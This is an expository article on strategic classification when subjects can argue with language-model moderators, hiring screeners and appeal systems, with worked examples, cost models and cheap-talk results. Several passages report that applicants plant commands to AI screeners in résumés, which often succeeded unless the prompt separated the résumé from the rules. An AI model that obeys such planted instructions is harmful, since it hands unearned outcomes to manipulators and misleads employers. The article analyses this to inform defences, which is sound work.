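# Strategic Classification When the Applicant Can Argue: Theory for Language Model Moderation and Screening

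## Classifiers that read what their subjects say

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects spend effort or money to change their features and get a favourable decision. A classifier is any procedure that sorts cases into categories, such as a spam filter or a bank's test for loans, and a feature is any fact about the case that the procedure uses. For example, a borrower who learns that the bank counts credit cards may cancel two before applying. The borrower is the *agent*, the person or program being classified, who wants the favourable decision. Machine learning researchers built the theory around classifiers that take a fixed list of numbers, so an agent can influence the decision only by changing those numbers.

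Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accept prose as input, so when a company uses one to moderate posts or screen job applications, the people being judged can address it. A user can write that a post quoted an insult in order to condemn it, and an applicant can explain a gap in employment. Such text is an *argument*, meaning text an agent adds to influence the decision without changing what is being judged, such as the post or the employment history. An argument may give the classifier true information it could not otherwise have had, or it may only be what anyone who wanted the same outcome would write.

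### One text for the rules and the case

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which accompanied the release of two freely available moderation models, compares them with traditional safety classifiers. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe under a written policy, but it never receives the policy itself. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy and the content together and return a decision with written reasoning. The same model could serve a video-game forum with a policy about discussions of cheating and a review site with a policy about fake reviews, and each operator could change its rules by editing the policy text.

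The operator writes a policy P, and software places the submission x after it, often between markers showing where x starts and ends. If the procedure invites the subject to comment, the software adds the comment m too. The language model then generates a label or a score, and ordinary software acts on it. The model therefore computes a decision d = f(P, x, m), rather than the d = g(x) of a traditional classifier, and P, x and m are all parts of one string of text. P can make up most of that string. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and 26,298 in Meta's.

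In résumé screening, the job requirements and screening rules take the place of P, and the argument is usually part of the résumé itself, which is already a piece of advocacy. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) usefully distinguishes evaluation from authority. Recognising that an unusual career satisfies a requirement is evaluation, so the applicant's words ought to bear on it, but waiving the requirement takes authority that the applicant doesn't have. Since the rules and the résumé both reach the model as natural language, the model has to keep them apart, and some applicants exploit this by planting instructions to the AI screener in their résumés. In tests by Roy and colleagues, these often worked unless the prompt marked off the résumé from the screening instructions.

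Roy and colleagues tried six forms of decision, including a shortlist-or-reject verdict, a numerical score and a ranking of several candidates. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did, and when the model compared two résumés, their order affected which one it chose. For peer review, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, gave models criteria, a rating scale and a paper. The models returned a summary, strengths and weaknesses, an overall rating and a statement of confidence.

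### Where such systems are in use

The most visible deployment is at Meta, which announced in March that over the next few years it would give more of its content enforcement to advanced AI systems and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, according to Financial Times reporting cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The models were to handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year.

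Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether decisions have improved. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reported that Meta employees had told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be right, because the average over all enforcement can improve while decisions on difficult cases get worse. Difficult cases are probably more common among appeals than in enforcement overall.

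In a comparison from outside the companies, Majumdar and colleagues labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and gave several models the platform's policy. On 1,000 posts drawn at random, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. (F1 combines the share of violations that a system finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The gap is large, but only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were violations, so a handful of decisions would shift either figure. The best model found 67% of the violations, but the annotators considered 45% of the posts it flagged to be safe.

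OpenAI runs a similar reasoning model on its own products, usually after small, fast classifiers have selected the material worth the expense of running it. The company acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that works from the policy alone.

Roy and colleagues cite commercial hiring tools that extract skills and job histories for matching, and others that assess candidates against recruiter-approved qualifications. A recruiter may make the final decision, but the tool influences which applications get attention. Peer review is less automated. Li and colleagues note that ICML, a large machine learning conference, allows reviewers some use of language models in 2026, and they cite a Nature survey in which more than half of researchers said they already use AI tools when reviewing. In peer review, the model's rating is advice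 to a person, who may or may not check it.

### Appeals

An appeal is the clearest case of a subject arguing with a moderator. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy lets people repeat a slur or someone else's speech to condemn or report on it, as long as their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post. The decision therefore depends on the poster's intention, which the post itself may not show.

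Meta changed its appeals procedure because of a case about a Facebook comment. A user in the United States posted a version of a meme in which a character with a Turkish flag for a face hesitates between two buttons, labeled with a denial of the Armenian genocide and a claim that its victims deserved it. Meta removed the comment, but the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reversed the removal. A majority of its members held that the comment fell under the exception for condemning hatred. The Board then recommended that users be able to claim such an exception when they appeal. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals*, the company let users add context to appeals on Facebook from August 2023 and on Instagram from November. The two platforms received more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024.

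It is hard to establish how many appeals language models now decide. According to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, human reviewers usually handle them, and Meta promised in March that people would keep a key role in appeals against the disabling of accounts. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, wrote in July that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, describe an arrangement in between, where a chatbot takes down the user's context or rebuttal and summarises it for a human reviewer, who then reads the argument in the model's words. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites public comment on how appeals and review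 should work.

People who report content also argue their case, as its authors do. European Union law requires anyone who reports illegal content to a platform to include a sufficiently substantiated explanation. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) have already tested language models that help people prepare such reports.

### The terms of the game

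The terms here come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. An agent's *type* is the information about the agent that is hidden from the classifier, such as whether a post's author meant to condemn the slur in it. A *best response* is the action that serves a party best, given what the others do. For example, if a platform rejects every appeal that lacks an explanation, an author who wants a post restored will include one. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each party, that are all best responses to each other, as when every driver in a country keeps to the right because all the others do.

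Classifiers err in two directions. A *false acceptance* gives the favourable decision to an agent who should not have it, such as when a moderator restores an attack on a religious group because its author called it satire. A *false rejection* withholds the decision from an agent who should have it, as Meta did, in the Board's judgment, with the two-buttons meme. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the company's mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced in a quarter. That could still mean more than a hundred million mistaken removals, and the figure does not show what share of all removals were mistaken.

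The order of moves matters as well. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one party fixes its action first and the others respond to it. With a classifier, play runs as follows:

1. The decision maker announces a rule f.
2. Each agent, knowing the rule and its own type t, submits its best response a(t, f).
3. The decision maker applies f to what it has received.

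The leader solves this backwards, predicting the submissions that would follow each rule it might announce and choosing the rule that maximises E[U(f(a(t, f)), t)], where U is the decision maker's payoff and E is the average over types. An employer who plans to shortlist everyone with a certain certificate should expect applicants to buy the certificate, and should judge the plan by the applicants it will then attract. Much of the theory concerns the agent's cost of making such changes.

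All this assumes *commitment*, the decision maker's ability to fix a rule in advance and keep to it after seeing the submission. Suppose a platform announces that staff will investigate one appeal in ten, and the threat keeps every author honest. The investigations then cost money and catch no one, so the platform would rather skip them, but a committed platform carries them out. Commitment never hurts the decision maker, provided that agents who are indifferent between two responses choose the one the decision maker prefers, because the decision maker can always commit to what it would have done anyway. Without commitment, each decision has to be a best response to what the decision maker believes after seeing the submission, and the analyst looks for an equilibrium instead.

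A deployed language model fits the leader's role fairly well, since its weights and policy text stay fixed while thousands of people write to it. But it differs from the textbook game in two ways. Agents in that game know the rule, whereas Bluesky, for example, does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, and even the operator of a language model cannot write down the function f that the weights and prompt jointly produce. The ease of revision that OpenAI counts as an advantage also weakens commitment, because a platform can change its policy in an afternoon.

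### A thousand appeals

A small invented example makes the later arguments easier to compare. A platform has removed 1,000 posts for abuse, and all 1,000 authors appeal. In 300 cases the author was quoting abuse to criticise it, which the policy permits. The other 700 posts are violations. The platform knows these proportions but cannot tell from the posts alone which are which, while each author knows the truth about his or her own. A language model decides every appeal on the platform's behalf, with the following payoffs to the platform:

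| | Permitted post (300) | Violation (700) |
|---|---|---|
| Restore | +1 | −1 |
| Leave down | 0 | 0 |

Every author values restoration at 1, whether or not the post is a violation, so how much an author wants a post restored is no evidence of which kind it is.

If p is the probability that a post is permitted, restoring it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when p exceeds one half. With no further information, p is 0.3 for every post. Restoring all of them would yield 300 − 700 = −400, so the platform restores none and gets 0. It makes no false acceptances and 300 false rejections, so it is right in 70% of cases. A platform that could see every author's type would get 300.

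Appeals can help the platform only by separating permitted posts from violations. If the model restores a share a of the permitted posts and a share b of the violations, the platform's payoff is 300a − 700b, which beats restoring nothing only when b is less than 3a/7. With 80% of permitted posts and 20% of violations restored, the payoff is 240 − 140 = 100. If users whose posts broke the rules learn to write better appeals and b rises to 40%, the payoff falls to 240 − 280 = −40, and the platform would do better to ignore the appeals and restore nothing. These conclusions can depend on the choice of equal weights, +1 for a restored permitted post and −1 for a restored violation. If a restored violation subtracted less than 3/7 from the payoff, a platform that ignored the appeals would do best to restore everything.

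Several fields bear on this platform's problem, but nobody has fully combined them. Strategic classification provides the leader-follower game and a careful account of the effort or money agents need to change their features, but in its standard form agents cannot argue. Economists who study evidence and signalling have worked out when a message should change a reader's mind, depending on the effort or money needed to send it and who can send it. They normally assume that the reader draws the correct inference from each message, which nobody should assume about a language model without testing it. Computer scientists who study provers and verifiers ask whether a checker of limited ability can accept true claims and resist false ones, however cleverly someone argues for them. They usually leave out the effort or money that arguing takes and how common false claims are. Experiments on language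 models provide the shares a and b for particular models and arguments, but most don't account for how authors would adapt once the model was in place. Analysing even these thousand appeals requires applying results from one field in another, where a theorem proved for a rational reader or a fixed list of features may no longer hold.

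## Changing features at a cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its standard model and introduced it with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that the number matters can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The number of books then predicts success much less well than it did before.

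In the model, the decision maker publishes a classifier f, which turns a list of features x into 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). An agent with true features x may submit different features x′, at a cost c(x, x′) that both sides know, and picks the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

If f already accepts x, the agent changes nothing. Otherwise the agent moves to the lowest-cost x′ that f accepts, provided the move costs less than 1, the value of acceptance. The agent's type stays fixed, since buying books doesn't make a child more able. Each agent's result depends only on its own submission, so the model leaves out contests for a limited number of places.

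Let Δ(x) stand for the features that an agent with true features x ends up submitting, and let y be the correct decision about that agent. The *strategic risk* of a classifier is its error rate once agents have responded to it:

R(f) = Pr[f(Δ(x)) ≠ y].

Ordinary machine learning minimises the error rate on unaltered features, Pr[f(x) ≠ y]. A classifier can have a very low error rate on these features and still have a high strategic risk.

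### A threshold and who pays for it

Suppose that 1,000 job applicants have test scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that those above 0.5 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, and raising a score costs 5 per unit, so nobody will raise a score by more than 0.2. If the employer accepts everyone who scores at least 0.5, the 200 unqualified applicants between 0.3 and 0.5 will raise their scores to 0.5. If the employer moves the threshold to 0.7, reaching it costs an applicant at 0.49 1.05, which is more than acceptance is worth, but costs anyone above 0.5 less than 1. Only qualified applicants are then accepted, and the strategic risk falls from 20% to zero.

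The higher threshold eliminates the employer's errors, but it moves the cost of gaming from unqualified applicants to qualified ones. A qualified applicant at 0.55 now has to buy 0.15 of extra score for 0.75, which leaves only 0.25 of the job's value. Together, the 200 qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 spend 100, the same amount the 200 unqualified applicants spent to pass the lower threshold.

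Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, gave this cost a name and a definition. The *social burden* of a classifier is the least that a qualified agent must spend to gain acceptance, averaged over all qualified agents:

B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | y = 1 ].

In the example, the social burden is 0 at a threshold of 0.5 and 100/500 = 0.2 at a threshold of 0.7. The naive classifier is the one that would be best if nobody responded. Milli and colleagues proved that any classifier more accurate than the naive one against strategic agents also has a higher social burden. This holds for any cost function that always assigns a higher cost to looking more likely to be qualified.

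They argue that earlier work considered only two extremes, ignoring gaming or maximising accuracy, and that many institutions should choose a threshold between them. A threshold of 0.6 would let in 100 unqualified applicants, half as many as the naive threshold, at a social burden of 0.05, a quarter of the burden at 0.7. Preventing the last few errors places the greatest burden on honest people.

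The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose some applicants cannot afford coaching and so pay 10 per unit instead of 5. A qualified applicant in this group with a score of 0.55 would need to spend 1.5, more than the job is worth, and so gives up. The threshold made no mistakes about the other applicants, but it wrongly rejects everyone in this group who scores between 0.5 and 0.6. Milli and colleagues found, in theory and in a case study of American credit scores, that the gap in burden between advantaged and disadvantaged groups grows as the institution becomes more accurate.

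### Learning a rule from people who respond to it

The employer in the example knew the costs, the spread of scores and the qualification line. Hardt and colleagues asked what a decision maker can achieve with only the cost function and a sample of people whose true features and correct labels it has. Their main positive result covers *separable* costs, which have the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

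Buying books fits this form because going from 50 books to 100 costs any household the price of 50 books. Separability helps because an agent's ability to gain acceptance then depends on one number, c₁(x). An agent can gain by moving to some accepted x′ only if c₁(x) is greater than the lowest c₂ among accepted points, minus 1. Any rule the decision maker publishes therefore ends up accepting everyone whose c₁ exceeds some cutoff, so the learner only has to find a good cutoff. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm does this efficiently and gets as close as desired to the best achievable accuracy, even where the true rule would be intractable to learn in the ordinary way.

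For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the difficulty to local optima, which are roughly the rules that no small change would improve. No algorithm can find them in polynomial time unless every problem in a large class of local-search problems is also solvable in polynomial time.

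Often the decision maker has no sample of unaltered features and must learn while agents arrive one by one. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, measured success in this setting by *Stackelberg regret*. This is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule in hindsight, where the agents would have responded to that rule instead:

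Regret = Σₜ loss(fₜ, Δ_fₜ(xₜ), yₜ) − min_f Σₜ loss(f, Δ_f(xₜ), yₜ).

The second term is easy to get wrong because applicants would have responded differently to a different threshold. After the employer uses a threshold of 0.5, its records show a crowd of unqualified people at exactly 0.5 and the qualified people above it. A threshold of 0.501 would separate the two groups perfectly in those records, but if the employer had used it, applicants from 0.301 upwards would have moved to 0.501, and the employer would have made 199 errors instead of 200. Stackelberg regret compares the employer with the threshold of 0.7, which would have made no errors even after applicants responded to it. An employer that kept raising its threshold just past the crowd would stop at 0.6, where half the people in the crowd are qualified and its records show no benefit from going higher.

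Dong and colleagues do not assume that costs are known. Their learner sees neither an agent's true features nor its cost function, and agents may differ in both. They do assume that agents want a higher score rather than a yes, that doubling a change more than doubles its cost, and that only agents who deserve rejection respond strategically. The last assumption is partly about fairness, since even an accurate spam filter is of little use if legitimate senders have to disguise their mail to get through it. Under these assumptions and some mathematical regularity conditions, the learner's problem is convex (it has no misleading local optima), and average regret shrinks towards zero.

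In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023) represented the possible changes as a *manipulation graph*. Each point is a possible list of features, and an edge joins two lists if an agent can switch between them. Suppose one of N candidate rules would make no errors. Without strategic agents, a learner who follows the majority of the candidates not yet proved wrong makes at most about log N mistakes. With strategic agents, the same procedure can err on every agent. Ahmadi and colleagues gave an algorithm whose mistakes are at most proportional to D log N, where D is the largest number of neighbours any point has. They also proved that any deterministic algorithm can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to D.

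*Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the number of both mistakes and manipulations for linear classifiers. It assumes a clear gap between the true features of the two groups, a cost that is a known multiple of a known distance, and a known direction in which agents will move. The paper also gives examples in which the guarantees fail without these assumptions.

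All these results assume the agent's type is fixed, which *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) criticises as often too restrictive. An applicant who studies for the test may become better at the job. If the extra 0.15 of score reflected real learning, the 0.75 spent on it would not all be wasted, and an employer might want a threshold that encouraged more people to spend it.

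### Keeping the classifier secret

Hardt and colleagues rejected keeping the rule secret as a general solution to gaming because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. Later work has found that secrecy helps in some cases and does harm in others.

Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, give agents a belief about which classifier is in use and let the decision maker release true but incomplete information about it. In one of their examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, only agents at 1.9 or above are qualified, acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score costs 1 per unit. If the threshold is published, the best choice is 2, the top of the scale, but it classifies only 55% of agents correctly because everyone at 1 or above will raise their score to reach it. Suppose instead that the true threshold is 2, but agents put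 a 90% chance on 1.8 and a 10% chance on 2. An unqualified agent at 1.5 raises the score to 1.8 and stops, since going on to 2 would cost another 0.2 and add only 10 percentage points to the expected chance of acceptance. An agent at 1.95 already expects a 90% chance and raises the score by 0.05 to gain the other 10 points. The threshold then accepts all the qualified agents and nobody else.

This perfect result depends on agents being badly mistaken. They assign a 90% probability to a threshold that the decision maker never uses. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, tested how long such ignorance lasts. Their simulated agents shared reports of past decisions, 5% of which were wrong, and updated their beliefs about which of several decision trees was in use. With few reports, hiding the tree worked at least as well as any other method tested. On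 credit card fraud data, the advantage of hiding it disappeared within 100 reports, and accuracy was as low as if agents had known the tree from the start. Users of a large platform could easily share that many reports on a public forum.

Secrecy can also lead to more mistakes while the decision maker is still learning. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied agents who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, like students who rely on last year's admission cutoffs. When agents know the current rule, those who cannot satisfy it have no reason to change their features, so the decision maker sees their true ones. When agents rely on old rules, they may change their features in vain, and the decision maker cannot tell what the true ones were. In the worst case, this multiplies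 the decision maker's mistakes by the number of different starting points that can lead to the same submission, or by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much weight agents give to older rules. When γ = 0.9, the second factor is 10.

Shao and colleagues' result holds for deterministic learners when some rule in the candidate class would make no errors. In their model, a decision maker that already had such a rule and kept it would make no mistakes, whether or not the rule was secret. The harm comes from combining secrecy with frequent revision, as a platform does when it edits an unpublished policy every few weeks.

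The case for secrecy also depends on which errors matter. For scores with a threshold at or above the true qualification line, Cohen and colleagues proved that publishing the rule gives the fewest false rejections of any disclosure policy. A qualified agent who doesn't know the rule may move too little or not try. Disclosing nothing, however, never gives more false acceptances than publishing. A platform that worries mainly about silencing people who broke no rule therefore has a reason to publish, while one that worries mainly about restoring abusive content has some reason not to.

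### Leaving part of the decision to chance

A decision maker can also publish a random rule, which gives each score a probability of acceptance. Braverman and Garg (2020) studied such rules in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. If the probability rises slowly enough, a higher score never improves an agent's chances by more than it costs, so nobody changes their features. In the job example, the probability may rise by at most 5 per unit of score. The employer can reject everyone below 0.4, accept everyone above 0.6, and raise the chance steadily from 0 to 1 in between. An applicant at 0.45 then has a 25% chance and cannot profitably improve it.

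| Rule for the 1,000 applicants | Unqualified accepted | Qualified rejected | Spent by unqualified | Spent by qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.6 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Chance rising from 0.4 to 0.6 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Braverman and Garg judge rules by *efficiency*, which is accuracy minus what qualified people spend, averaged over the whole population. The threshold of 0.7 scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the random rule scores 0.95. They proved that, for a broad class of costs, some rule under which nobody changes their features has the highest efficiency. However, the random rule rejects by chance 25 qualified applicants whom the threshold of 0.7 would have accepted.

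Randomness improves accuracy itself when scores are so easy to raise that no threshold can keep out all the unqualified applicants. If raising a score costs k per unit, the accurate threshold is 0.5 + 1/k, which is above the highest possible score when k is below 2. At k = 1.25, the employer's best threshold is a perfect score, which lets in 300 unqualified applicants. A chance of acceptance that rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.1 to 1 at a score of 0.9 makes 200 errors instead. As k falls towards zero, the permitted slope flattens until every applicant has the same chance of acceptance.

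Geary and Gouk found the same pattern in data. They published a pair of decision trees and applied one at random to each agent, so agents had to choose one tree to game or bear the cost of satisfying both. On three datasets, the pair was more accurate than the best single tree by up to 0.08, 0.13 and 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only when the cost of gaming was intermediate. At high costs nobody gamed, and at very low costs everyone could satisfy both trees. Unlike a secret rule, the published pair kept its advantage when agents shared what they had seen, because the next agent's tree hadn't been drawn yet.

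A random rule depends heavily on the employer's commitment to it. Once nobody is gaming, the employer knows everyone's true score and would do better to accept exactly those above 0.5. Braverman and Garg proved that the employer always has an incentive to abandon the random rule when it is more accurate than every deterministic one. If applicants expect the employer to do so, they start gaming again. A random rule may also be illegal because it treats identical applicants differently. Braverman and Garg suggest blurring the features instead, for example by limiting what the decision maker sees, since it is easier to withhold information from an institution than to make it ignore what it knows.

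Ahmadi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about timing, but they study a different setting. In their online setting, a learner that draws its classifier after agents respond can suffer regret that grows in proportion to the number of agents. A learner that draws the classifier first and shows it to the agent can keep regret growing more slowly. An adversary chooses which agent comes next, and the learner needs randomness against that adversary rather than against the agents. Braverman and Garg assume a fixed population that the decision maker already understands. The employer in the example fits that assumption, while a new platform with hostile users may be closer to Ahmadi and colleagues' setting.

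Neither setting includes second attempts. If the applicant at 0.45 could apply three times for free, the chance of at least one acceptance would rise from 25% to 58%. A language model that gives varying verdicts on the same text has this weakness, and its randomness does little good because nobody chose the probabilities to make gaming unprofitable.

### How people respond in practice

The threshold of 0.7 is right only if applicants weigh costs and gains accurately. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao et al., 2026) replaces the calculating agent with one that follows prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk in which people feel losses more strongly than gains, judge results against a personal reference point, and overweight small chances. If applicants felt each unit of cost as two, they would raise their scores by at most 0.1. The employer would then turn away 100 qualified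 people between 0.5 and 0.6 to prevent gaming that would not have happened. Lv and colleagues call this *over-defence*. The opposite error, *under-defence*, occurs when agents overestimate their chances or fear rejection so much that they change more than the classifier was built to withstand.

Lv and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on rational agents can lose accuracy in both ways, and their alternative performed well in experiments on synthetic and real datasets. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) ran user studies and found support for the idea that people misjudge how much each feature counts. They put too much effort into some features and too little into others. In theory, this can leave the firm better or worse off than rational agents would, so a designer cannot treat the rational model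 as a worst case.

Another reason to doubt that people compute best responses is that the problem can be too hard. Cohen and colleagues proved that when agents are unsure which of n classifiers is in use, the number of steps needed to find the best response can grow exponentially with n, even with only two features.

Agents who follow a language model's advice may behave more as the theory predicts. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) simulated 1,000 agents in each of five settings, including hiring and loan applications. It asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each agent should divide its effort among features such as education and income, and compared the advice with the theoretical best response. On average, the advice raised scores and real qualifications about as much as the theory predicted or more, and GPT-5 outperformed the theoretical model in two settings.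 The advice matched the theory less closely for individual agents, because the language models spread effort more evenly across features and varied their advice more from person to person.

The agents were simulated and followed the advice exactly, which real applicants might not do. Even so, the result weakens the case for secrecy, because the language models produced useful advice without access to the decision rule, apparently by drawing on general information about lending and hiring. An employer who hides an ordinary rule may therefore conceal very little from applicants who use such models, and better ones are now publicly available.

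### When the feature is free text

The model fits cover letters and appeals less well than it fits test scores, and the first problem is the cost function. Most of the theory measures cost by the distance between x and x′. A language model can reword a whole page with almost no effort, but an applicant needs years of study before they can truthfully add one sentence saying they hold a medical licence. The distance between two texts is therefore a poor measure of the cost of changing one into the other.

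Hardt and colleagues' experiment on spam suggests a better measure of cost, which is what the author loses by changing the text. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose from each change, and pointed out that a message meant to spread a malicious link is useless without the link. This measure works for posts, since someone who wants to insult a group can alter the spelling but cannot drop the insult. It works less well for appeals, where the author may lose nothing by giving a false explanation.

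The proof about social burden also may not apply to text. Milli and colleagues assume that looking more qualified always takes more effort, and that people who start out closer to qualified need less of it. But a qualified applicant who writes badly may have to work harder on a convincing letter than an unqualified applicant who writes fluently. Honest people can still bear a burden then, but the theorem no longer shows that this burden must rise with the classifier's accuracy.

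The online guarantees are not useful here either. If an appeal has 20 places where the author could choose between two wordings, it has more than a million versions, and each is a neighbour of the others in the manipulation graph. A limit on mistakes proportional to that number is no use to a platform with 1,000 appeals to decide. A useful guarantee would have to treat most of these versions as equivalent, which a language model may not do.

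It also becomes harder to say whether the classifier is public. A platform that publishes its policy but not its model has made a partial disclosure in Cohen and colleagues' sense, since the policy rules out many classifiers without identifying the one in use. If anyone can download the model, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, publishing the policy and the rest of the prompt discloses the whole classifier. An author can then test drafts on their own copy until one succeeds, without knowing why it does.

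Whether the type is fixed depends on what the platform is judging. If a user deletes a slur from a post and resubmits it, the new post may really comply with the policy, in which case the edit is an improvement rather than a trick. If the user appeals without editing the post, its type stays the same.

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, any change to the features that leaves the type unchanged hides information, so the decision maker always prefers to see the original features. An appeal can instead add a fact that the features never contained, such as whom the author was quoting and why. In the example of the thousand appeals, a platform that stopped its users from adding anything would get a payoff of 0.

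## Adding arguments to the model, and arguments anyone can make

An appeal gives the platform two things to read, the post and what its author writes about it, so the model needs a second input and a second cost. Suppose that an agent of type t has true features x and submits features x′ together with a message m. The agent's payoff is

f(x′, m) − c(x, x′) − k(m, t).

Here c is still the cost of changing the features, f is now the probability of acceptance, and k is the cost of sending the message. The formula adds a message cost, taken from economics, to the payoff that Hardt and colleagues gave their agents, and the combination is not an established model.

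The cost c depends on the agent's original features, while k depends on facts about the agent that the features may not show. Two authors can therefore submit identical posts and still have different values of k for the same argument.

### Kinds of argument

The nearest precedent is Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, where a decision maker commits to a rule and agents pay to send signals. Kephart's cost, like k, depends on both the type and the signal. It may be zero for everyone, either zero or infinite, or something in between, and the same division sorts the arguments in an appeal:

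| Kind of argument | Cost k(m, t) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Equal for all types | "I was quoting this to condemn it" |
| Costly signal | Finite for all types, but higher for some | A detailed account of the exchange, which is easier to remember than to invent |
| Hard evidence | Infinite for some types | A link to the earlier post that the author was quoting |

Kephart illustrates costly signals with a seller whose crate of produce is fresh, decent or rotten. A sale is worth 20 to the seller. Dyeing produce to look fresh costs 10 if it is decent and 30 if it is rotten. A buyer who accepts only fresh-looking crates gets the fresh and the decent ones, because a seller of rotten produce would lose 10 by dyeing and selling it.

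The same statement can be a different kind of argument under different procedures. "I was quoting this to condemn it" is cheap talk if nobody ever checks it. If the platform investigates some appeals and suspends authors who lied, the statement becomes a costly signal, because making it is riskier for a liar than for an honest author.

Two sorts of text need separate treatment because k does not capture how they work. One is an argument that saves the classifier reasoning it could have done itself. For example, an author may point out that the last line of the post calls the quoted insult disgraceful. That line is already part of x, so the perfect reasoner assumed in economic models would learn nothing from the remark, but a language model that had overlooked the line might. Such an argument takes every author the same effort to write, yet the classifier can check it against the post without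 knowing what the author intended. The theory of provers and verifiers deals with claims of this sort.

The other sort is text that works as an instruction to the language model, like the commands to AI screeners that Roy and colleagues planted in résumés. A command to shortlist a candidate is not evidence that the candidate is qualified, so the rational reader assumed in economic theory would ignore it. In the formula, it is a message m that gives a high f(x′, m) and that every type can send at the same cost.

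### Why free claims cannot separate the types

Suppose every agent values acceptance at 1 and can send any message, and all messages take the same effort, which we can set to zero. Consider all the agents who submit the same features x′.

1. The cost c(x, x′) is the same whichever message the agent attaches, so the choice of message affects only f(x′, m).
2. The agent therefore picks a message with the highest chance of success. An appeal form with a length limit allows only finitely many messages, so a highest chance exists. Call it F(x′) = max f(x′, m) over all m.
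3. The type t does not appear in f(x′, m). Honest and dishonest agents choose from the same messages with the same chances, so the same messages are best for both.
4. Several messages may tie for best, and different types may favour different ones, but each succeeds with probability F(x′). Among agents who submit x′, acceptance does not depend on type.

This reasoning holds however f works, whether f is a careful human reader, a language model, or a rule that decides partly at random. It also covers a chatbot that interviews the author, if m stands for the author's whole plan for answering questions. Interviews can help only if some types find it harder to answer the questions well, in which case k is no longer equal across types.

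Commitment does not make free claims useful either, because a rule that ignored messages and accepted with probability F(x′) would give every agent the same result as f. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) uses the same step, replacing a classifier with the maximum over the reports each agent can make. Commitment can still help with decisions about features, as it did for the employer who held to a threshold of 0.7. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, call the problem "hopeless" if every type can make every report and all want the same outcome. They study agents who can imitate only some of the other types.

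In the appeals example, all 1,000 posts look alike to the platform, so every author gets the same chance F. The platform's payoff is 300F − 700F = −400F, so its best choice is F = 0.

A platform without commitment does no better. In equilibrium, every message that authors send must succeed equally often, since nobody would send a message with a lower chance. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, state this condition for any sender (the party who knows the truth) whose wishes do not depend on the truth. The platform's estimates of the probability that a post is permitted must average 0.3 across the messages it receives, so at least one message leaves that estimate below one half. The platform leaves posts with that message down, so the message never succeeds, and therefore no other message does either.

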